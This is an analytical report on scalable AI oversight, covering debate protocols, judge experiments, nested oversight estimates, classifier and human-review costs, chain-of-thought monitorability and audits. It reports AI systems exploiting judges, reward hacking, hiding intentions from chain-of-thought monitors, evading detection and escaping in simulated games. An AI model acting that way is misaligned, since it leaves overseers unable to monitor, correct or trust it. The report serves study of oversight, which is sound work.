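A constant number of judgments can still be very large. The published protocol for varying judges requires 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K. For K = 1, that is about 20 million human judgments per debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make a proof work, and the version they checked by computer uses different ones. The theorem shows that the number of human judgments needn't grow with the length of the argument, but it doesn't show that collecting them is practical. If K is as large as the square root of T, the number does grow with the argument's length.

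*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the human effort of oversight by *debate query complexity*, the number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar guarantees with one model and no opponent.

The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that someone with enough time must be able to check the entire written argument. For a large program, the model would have to document how and why every piece of code works.

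### Errors that nobody can find

Models could avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into parts and expanding only the disputed part, as in the payments example. But a dishonest model could then hide an error where neither side can find it.

Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The model divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The challenger can run a quick test that shows the number has factors without finding them, so one of the 100 claims must be false. To identify the false claim, the challenger would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

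This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments. A business forecast built on thousands of small assumptions could have the same weakness.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the challenger's job so that it doesn't have to find the error:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
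2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The models split that subclaim in the same way. In the last round, a human judgment settles the bet.

For the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each of the 100 ranges a 99% chance of containing no factor, while still treating exactly one of them as containing a factor. The prover can't identify that range, so it will probably pick one without a factor, where the estimate is wrong by only one percentage point. Its reward is proportional to that error, so it gains almost nothing.

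#### The stability condition

An honest prover's task is now harder because the estimator can express doubt about many subclaims at once. The theorem therefore requires a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, because errors in a quarter of the favourable studies would be needed to remove the majority. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100.

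In a debate with d rounds after the initial claim, an honest prover that can answer all its subclaims and has a stable argument earns an average reward of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does. For any prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the average reward to at most

P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Developers can reduce η by giving the estimator more computation. With q subclaims per round, the debate's total computation grows as q × 2^(3q) × n × d³/η². For the same n, d and η, using ten subclaims per round instead of two would take about 84 million times as much computation, so in practice the prover would have to use very few.

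Each debate ends with one human judgment, but training needs many debates. The number needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates. Under the older procedure, with ten subclaims per round and a challenger that has to guess, it would be about 100,000.

The protocol creates false blocks because it rejects some correct arguments as unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

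### Where the assumptions fail for current models

Training doesn't produce optimal play. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) accepts that training can reach only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy. In one possible failure that Irving and colleagues describe, both models become honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one of them starts to lie again.

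The doubly-efficient theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately. Current models have a lot of information about human opinions, but an honest model can still lose a debate if it wrongly predicts what a reviewer will accept.

The most serious gap is that the judge may be unable to check the final step of a debate. A clerk can check a subtraction, but a debate about a tax reform may end with "this rule will discourage small firms from hiring", which is itself hard to judge. If people get the final step wrong in 20% of cases, even perfect debaters can't prevent those errors. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over many debates, but if judges share prejudices, training would reward the false claims they are inclined to believe.

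Most experiments with current models test whether reading a debate helps a judge. They don't test the theorems directly, because the researchers instruct existing models to debate instead of training them to.

### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single AI adviser, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

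Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a person could read the whole debate in about three minutes, and generating it took little computation.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With the single adviser, who argued for an assigned statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The debate figures are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If that was the sample, debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but the final accuracy may be no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Groups that used weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

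*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate improved human accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

These comparisons probably make debate look better than it would against a normal assistant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the adviser in the earlier experiments it reviews had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant is usually right. If it is right in 95% of cases, a reviewer who always agrees with it will be 95% accurate but catch none of its errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of assisted judges and concludes that it is hard to give useful help to people who know a system is mostly correct.

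### Experiments with model judges

People are too slow to judge millions of training examples, so developers would like weaker models to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues' results are discouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most other settings showed no gain comparable to that of human judges.

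This doesn't mean people are more accurate judges. Both models were right about 85% of the time before they read anything, which left less room for improvement. In the COVID-19 experiment, model judges instructed to imitate particular people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of debate that does not force any model to lie. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, a critic chose whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

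The critic raised the judge's score in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct ones they rejected stayed about the same. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two.

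The critic helped when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections instead of only summarising them. This finding rests on only five combinations, so it is a promising hypothesis that needs further testing. Before relying on a critic, a developer can test both conditions on problems with known answers.

A full debate required a solution, the critic's initial verdict, four speeches and the judge's decision. Dropping the four speeches made no measurable difference, so a company could get most of the benefit from a single critique while using less computing. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether the speeches are useful for training.

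Weak judges may do better when advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened the results of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. An agreed answer seems to have been easier for the weakest judge to check than two opposing arguments.

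There is also some evidence from training. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored) than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. In a separate experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

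### Oversight in layers

If a weak model can oversee a slightly stronger one, developers could repeat the process, starting with a model they trust and using it to check the next. If that model passes, it oversees a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would succeed.

They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat the oversight. They then gave every model an Elo rating, a measure of skill from chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_O and the opponent's is E_S, the overseer wins with probability

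p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_S − E_O)/400)).

An overseer rated equal to the system it oversees wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. They fitted curves relating general ability to skill in each role, and used them to estimate how often oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

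| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify one hidden opponent through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor finds a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor prevents an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge in debate would get 50% by guessing, so the debate figure is less impressive than its large lead over the others suggests. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in debate, while stronger debaters were no more successful at defeating the judge. In Backdoor Code, however, the opponents gained more from general ability than the overseers did.

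These percentages are projections. The models that Engels and colleagues tested in early 2025 covered a range of only 274 points, so a gap of 400 is outside the data. The opponents were also instructed to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

#### How many layers are best

More layers make each gap smaller, but oversight has to succeed at every layer. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and D the gap between their ratings in the game. If skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability, the chance that all n layers succeed is

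p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n).

With G = 800 and D = 400, the results are:

| Layers | Success at each layer | Success at all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four layers are best here, but the process still fails two times out of three. By comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety standard for nuclear reactors that requires the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

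If D is at least as large as G, a single layer is best, because the opponent has the advantage even against an overseer of equal general ability. If the game is very easy for the overseer, the best number of layers approaches G × ln(10)/400, which is about nine for a gap of 1,500 points. With the curves fitted to Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two layers are best over a middle range of gaps, and one is best for larger gaps.

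The formula multiplies the layers' chances of success as if they were independent. But a deceptive model that passes one check becomes the overseer for the next, so one failure could make all later checks worthless. A developer would need a way to test each newly trusted model without relying only on the one below it.

The formula also leaves out the computing that oversight requires. In the four-layer example, the last overseer is only 200 points below the system it checks. If both read the same material, the overseer may need a large fraction of the computing that the system uses, and the developer will already have used additional computing to test the models in between.

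## How much oversight is worth its cost

If an overseer needs almost as much computing as the system it checks, a developer has to decide whether the added safety is worth the money. The accounts department makes the same decision on a smaller scale when it weighs a cent of computing against a clerk's time, late payments and the occasional forged invoice.

### One formula for the four costs

The average cost per action of a gate and its failures is

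C = c + s × w + u × B + m × H,

where

- c is the cost of computing for the checks;
- s is the share of actions that a person reviews, and w is the cost of that person's time for one review;
- u is the share of actions that the gate wrongly blocks, and B is the cost of one such block;
- m is the share of actions that are dangerous and get through, and H is the expected harm from one of them.

Both u and m are shares of all actions. If 0.2% of actions are dangerous and the gate misses 17% of them, m is 0.034%.

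Suppose again that the company's agents propose 10,000 actions a week, 20 of them dangerous. The comparison also needs these values:

| Value | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the classifier | €0.01 per action | Assumption |
| One human review | €1.33 | Assumption: two minutes at €40 an hour |
| One false block | €5 | Assumption |
| Classifier's errors | Misses 17%, wrongly blocks 0.4% | Anthropic's tests of auto mode, as gu-log reports them |
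| Reviewer's errors | Misses 40%, wrongly blocks 6% | Yan's first group, which approved every action by hand |

The weekly costs for four designs are below. In the last one, the classifier flags actions and a person decides whether to release them.

| Design | Checks and false blocks | Dangerous actions missed | Total if each miss costs €10 | Total at €1,000 | Total at €18,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
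| No gate | €0 | 20 | €200 | €20,000 | €368,000 |
| A person approves every action | €16,330 | 8 | €16,400 | €24,300 | €163,500 |
| Classifier alone | €300 | 3.4 | €330 | €3,700 | €62,900 |
| Classifier, then a person | €190 | 10 | €290 | €10,200 | €184,900 |

The classifier is worth having once a missed action costs more than about €18. Human approval of every action costs more than the classifier and also misses more, so at these rates it is never the best choice. Human approval is better than no gate once a missed action costs more than about €1,360. That threshold rises to about €6,000 if the reviewers do as badly as the paid testers in Anthropic's August study.

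Putting a human reviewer after the classifier raises the number of misses from 3.4 to 10, because the reviewer releases some of the dangerous actions that the classifier caught. With these values, this design is never the cheapest, however much harm a missed action does. If false blocks are expensive, it can be. At €100 per false block, it costs least when a missed action does between about €42 and €550 of harm. The reviewer then helps mainly by releasing useful work that the classifier wrongly blocked.

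To catch more dangerous actions, the company would have to make the classifier more sensitive and have a careful reviewer check the longer list of flagged actions. Used alone, the first stage of auto mode misses only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it flags 8.5% of harmless calls. If a person reviews everything it flags, the two together miss fewer dangerous actions than the full classifier only if the person misses less than about 11% of those on the list. With a reviewer who misses 5%, the extra layer is worth its cost if each missed action does more than about €1,060 of harm. If each miss costs €18,400, the layer saves the company almost €20,000 a week.

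At that level of harm, missed actions account for more than 99% of the cost of using the classifier alone, and making computing free would lower the total by less than 0.2%. If each miss costs only €10, computing and false blocks account for most of the total.

All these thresholds depend heavily on the error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports overall rates of 81% for misses and 19.8% for false blocks in Ji and colleagues' test on deliberately ambiguous tasks. At those rates, the classifier would be worth having only if the harm per missed action exceeded about €2,600, instead of €18. A company should therefore measure the rates on its own agents' work before relying on such a calculation.

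### Whether people catch what the classifier misses

If two checks fail independently, the second should catch the same share of the cases the first missed as of the cases it caught. One can test this with data from Anthropic's August study, in which testers and auto mode each judged 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | People stopped it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
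| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of commands. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they stopped six, or about 5%. A result this low would occur by chance less than once in a hundred such studies, so people and the classifier seem to have trouble with the same commands, probably those that look harmless as text.

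In this study, the overlap raised the combined miss rate only slightly, from the 9.5% expected under independence to 10.4%, because people caught too few commands to lower it much in either case. The overlap would matter more with better reviewers. If reviewers caught 60% of all dangerous commands but only 23% of those the classifier allowed, the same ratio as for the testers, the combined miss rate would be 8.5%, almost twice the 4.4% expected under independence.

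Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If 0.2% of actions are dangerous and reviewers catch them at the testers' rate, it is worth having a person check every action the classifier allows when a missed dangerous action does more than about €117,000 of harm. This estimate counts only the cost of the reviewers' time. If 2% of actions are dangerous, as might be true of changes to a live database, the threshold falls to about €11,700. Anthropic's advice is therefore consistent with its own results, as long as users apply it to a small number of risky actions.

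The testers reviewed ordinary approval prompts, and they might have looked more or less closely at a short list of escalated cases. A clerk who knows that a classifier has flagged a payment may examine it more closely, but if most flags are false alarms, the clerk may start to release every flagged payment. The testers stopped only 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If they had judged a short list no better, sending them the blocked commands for review would have let most of those commands through. Designers of cascades would learn more from an experiment that gave reviewers only flagged cases than from another test of ordinary approval prompts.

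### Human review as a share of running costs

The most widely repeated figure on the cost of human oversight comes from banking. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, attributes to McKinsey the finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service AI agent, and tokens 20 to 25%.

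The original source, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, says only that tokens "frequently" account for that share in customer-service tasks at banks. McKinsey bases this on its experience with clients and doesn't name the banks or describe a survey. The percentages exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain an agent. McKinsey adds that token costs are significant for tasks that need a lot of computing, such as writing code, so the figure doesn't apply to coding agents.

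McKinsey's proportions are still plausible for this kind of work. McKinsey expects risk experts and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If a specialist earns $40 an hour, spends 15 minutes on each review and reviews 15% of runs, review costs an average of $1.50 per run. Tokens would then have to cost about $0.50 per run to match McKinsey's proportions. That $0.50 includes the agent's own work, so the computing for checks would cost even less.

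With those proportions, halving the number of reviews would save about 36% of the variable cost, while making tokens free would save less than 25%. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need human review. An agent can still be a good investment when review is expensive. In McKinsey's illustration, opening a bank account takes five to seven agents and two to four teams of human overseers, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

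Another way to judge an approval prompt is by its cost per refusal. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so at €1.33 per review a company would pay about €44 for each refusal. With Anthropic's earlier figure of 93%, it would pay €19. Many of these refusals have nothing to do with danger, so the cost per prevented accident would be much higher.

The formula leaves out the cost of the people who maintain and test the gate. A teaching exercise from Digital AI Finance assumes that a company in a regulated industry needs two to five specialists for this, at $400,000 to $800,000 a year. These are sample values, but they show how much the cost per action depends on volume. At 10,000 actions a week, $400,000 a year comes to 77 cents per action, far more than the cent assumed for the classifier. At 100 million actions a year, it is less than half a cent. Small companies will therefore probably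 buy their gates from a provider that can spread this cost over many customers.

### Logs and waiting time

A gate's verdicts are of little use to an investigator if nobody has recorded what the agent did. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that a bank can't practically keep and process a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use. They give no figure, but a rough estimate suggests that processing the records would cost far more than storing them.

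Suppose a bank's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, each with 100 steps, and every step adds 1,000 tokens of text, or about 4 kilobytes. A log of only the new text grows by 4 gigabytes a day. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a year's worth costs about $30 a month. A log of the full input to every model call repeats the earlier steps each time, so it grows about 50 times as fast and costs almost $1,500 a month to store, which a bank can easily afford.

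Having a model read the log is more expensive. The new text amounts to a billion tokens a day. McKinsey gives early July 2026 prices of $0.20 per million input tokens for an older lightweight model and $5 for GPT-5.5. Reading each day's log once would cost $200 with the lightweight model and $5,000 with GPT-5.5.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging in less detail and monitoring high-stakes work more heavily than tasks like meeting summaries. They also cite network security, where engineers may record only one packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate can reveal a change in an agent's general behaviour, but it would miss a single forged payment 99.9% of the time. For payments, it makes more sense to keep a short record of every one and sample only the reasoning behind them.

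Delay also costs money. If each hour of delay costs €10, two-minute reviews of all 10,000 actions add at least €3,300 a week, while a classifier that takes two seconds per action adds €56. When a person reviews only the 57 actions that the classifier flags, the cost of delay depends on how soon someone looks at them. An average wait of one hour adds about €570, three times the cost of the checks and false blocks in that design.

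Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which gives a rough idea of how much waiting for approval might matter to programmers. If auto mode caused the whole difference, teams that approve actions manually would be submitting a fifth fewer changes than they could. Anthropic could test this by switching auto mode on for randomly chosen teams. The number of changes is also a poor measure of their value, and even a real gain would create other work, because somebody has to review the additional code.

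### The monitorability tax

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads this text can sometimes detect that an agent is about to cheat on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict relevant properties of an agent's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than looking only at actions and answers.

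OpenAI also trained a series of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of up to about 100, and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more computing for each word, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text.

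The longer reasoning uses extra computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computing per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small one uses 2 units per token and needs 8,000 tokens. The small model uses 16,000 units instead of 10,000, so the tax is 60%. Even if the small model generates each token twice as fast, its answer takes four times as long.

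Those numbers are invented. OpenAI plots the tax on a chart but doesn't summarise it as a percentage. It also uses the term for the ability a developer gives up by spending extra computing on the small model instead of letting the large one reason for longer. It describes this loss as small but doesn't account for the longer wait. OpenAI trained each model only once and tested them on mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off may differ in other kinds of work.

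A developer can use the cost formula to check when such a tax is worth paying. If the tax adds €0.05 per action and lowers the miss rate from 17% to 12%, and 0.2% of actions are dangerous, it is worth paying when a missed dangerous action does more than €500 of harm. A developer can limit the extra computing by asking the model follow-up questions only when an answer looks suspicious. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the model's reasoning about these questions helped monitors more than its replies did.

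*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, used the same term for a sacrifice during training. If developers reward a model for a chain of thought that looks innocent, the model can learn to hide its intentions and still cheat. Developers may therefore have to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought, even though some pressure could improve the model's behaviour.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's documentation described the decrease as "substantial" and present across most output lengths. Having Astra write more is therefore unlikely to restore monitorability to Sol's level. In tests, Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

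OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The drop may well reflect better behaviour, but if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, less revealing reasoning could also have lowered the number. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use in its public service, so it is spending more on monitoring while each chain of thought reveals less.

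Training may reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for keeping information about its eventual output in its chain of thought. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to read, and it improved ordinary models on three benchmarks. If it also works on the largest models, developers could do part of the extra computation once, during training, instead of for every answer.

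### Rare but thorough checks

A company could also audit a few actions carefully and let the rest go through. If it audits a share p of actions and each audit uses A units of compute, auditing adds an average of p × A units per action. If each audit uses 100 times as much compute as the action it checks, auditing one action in 10,000 increases compute use by only 1%.

Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 post *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* argued about the overhead of oversight. One proposed that an AI should be ready to justify any decision to a human overseer, who would rarely ask and would then leave most of the evaluation to other AI systems. Another thought 1% was far too low an estimate of the overhead. If an AI invents an improvement to itself, explaining to a person why it is safe could take more work than inventing it. Even if the overseer never asks, the AI still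 has to predict what the overseer would conclude, so it can't skip preparing a justification.

The first commenter replied that the AI could act first and work out its justification only if audited. Looking for a decisive objection beforehand is part of choosing a good action anyway. This reply is reasonable for routine work, where an AI can learn from past audits what the overseer accepts, but less convincing for new kinds of action, which have no such record.

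Audits that are this rare can prevent harm only through deterrence. Suppose an outside company's agent can gain G by cheating, an audit detects cheating with probability δ, and the company then has to repay G and also loses a deposit L. Cheating doesn't pay if

p > G / (δ × (G + L)).

If overcharging brings in €50, the deposit is €5,000 and audits detect 80% of cheating, auditing about 1.2% of transactions is enough to make overcharging unprofitable. To do the same for a theft of €18,400, the company would have to audit 98% of transactions.

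Both results assume that the company can recover the money. If the thief keeps it, the condition becomes

p > G / (δ × L).

For the €18,400 theft, the right-hand side is 4.6. An audit rate cannot exceed 1, so even checking every transaction afterwards would not make the theft unprofitable. The company would need a larger deposit or a gate that stops the payment before it goes out.

Some harm is so large that no deposit could cover it. If an agent destroys the only copy of a hospital's records or helps someone release a pathogen, a later audit can establish who was responsible but can't undo the damage. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes or stop an owner who can disappear before the audit. Developers can give the model itself a similar incentive by penalising misconduct that audits uncover during training, but this works only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

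Random audits are better at finding repeated misconduct. If a company audits 1% of transactions and detects 80% of the cheating in those it audits, an agent that overcharges 100 times has a 55% chance of being caught. Audits can also reveal dangerous actions that a gate allowed, which the gate's records can't reveal. But in the accounts department, a 1% audit would cover 100 actions a week and include a dangerous one only about once every five weeks. The company could estimate its miss rate much sooner by planting test cases.

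### Who pays when competitors skip the checks

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging most individual subscribers and small teams for auto mode's classifier, which gives them one less reason to switch it off. Anthropic can afford this because the classifier uses few tokens. No provider could easily cover the cost of human reviewers, so the company that uses the agent has to pay for them.

That company will usually count only the harm it suffers itself. Suppose each missed action does €5,000 of damage, but €4,500 of it falls on suppliers or the public. The careful reviewer in the earlier example is worth having when a missed action does more than €1,060 of damage, so society as a whole would benefit from adding the reviewer. The company bears only €500 of the damage, so it will leave the reviewer out. Making it liable for all €5,000 would change its decision.

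The LessWrong commenters also disagreed about whether competition would rule out even a small overhead. The sceptic argued that a small loss of efficiency can be decisive, because customers have no reason to choose an AI that is 99% as efficient when anyone can copy the best one. For a business with a profit margin of 5%, a 1% increase in costs removes about a fifth of its profit. The other commenter thought that regulation could offset such a small gap by making it cost more than 1% to evade oversight. Both arguments depend on the size of the gap. A modest rule could offset the 1% overhead of a cascade of classifiers, but a design such as CaMeL, which lowered the strongest models' success rate by 13 percentage points, would need much stronger enforcement.

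Suppose two companies each earn €10 million a year before oversight costs and accident losses. Oversight costs €1 million a year, and a company that skips it has expected accident losses of €2 million a year. If only one company skips it, that company takes €3 million of business a year from the other.

| | The other company pays for oversight | The other company skips it |
|---|---|---|
| This company pays for oversight | €9 million | €6 million |
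| This company skips it | €11 million | €8 million |

Each company earns €2 million more by skipping oversight, whatever the other does. But each would earn €9 million if both paid for oversight, compared with €8 million if both skipped it. A shared rule makes paying for oversight the more profitable choice if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds €2 million. If a regulator catches one violation in five, the fine has to be more than €10 million. The sceptic on LessWrong doubted that outsiders could tell which projects were neglecting safety. A rule therefore works best for things that a regulator can measure, such as a gate's miss rate on secret test cases.

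Competition can also affect how developers build their models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before writing anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Such a standard would remove much of the advantage of a less readable design, but only among companies that follow it.

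*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, proposes that AI systems ask for approval before any consequential action and check that the person understands the reasons, perhaps with a quiz. If this takes 20 minutes instead of two, each approval costs €12 more. Suppose 1% of the actions are dangerous and the longer review lowers the reviewer's miss rate from 40% to 5%. The review would then be worth the extra €12 if a missed dangerous action causes more than about €3,400 of harm. The speaker expects strong pressure to abandon such approvals because they slow things down.

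He thinks a more serious flaw is that regulators could come under pressure to require approval where it adds nothing, and he compares this to a union's lobbying to preserve conductors' jobs on New York's subway. Rules that vary with the stakes would reduce this risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore already asks banks to match their controls to the risk and to the way they use AI. A regulator could also set a maximum miss rate for payments above a certain amount and let each bank choose whether to meet it with a classifier, a clerk or both.
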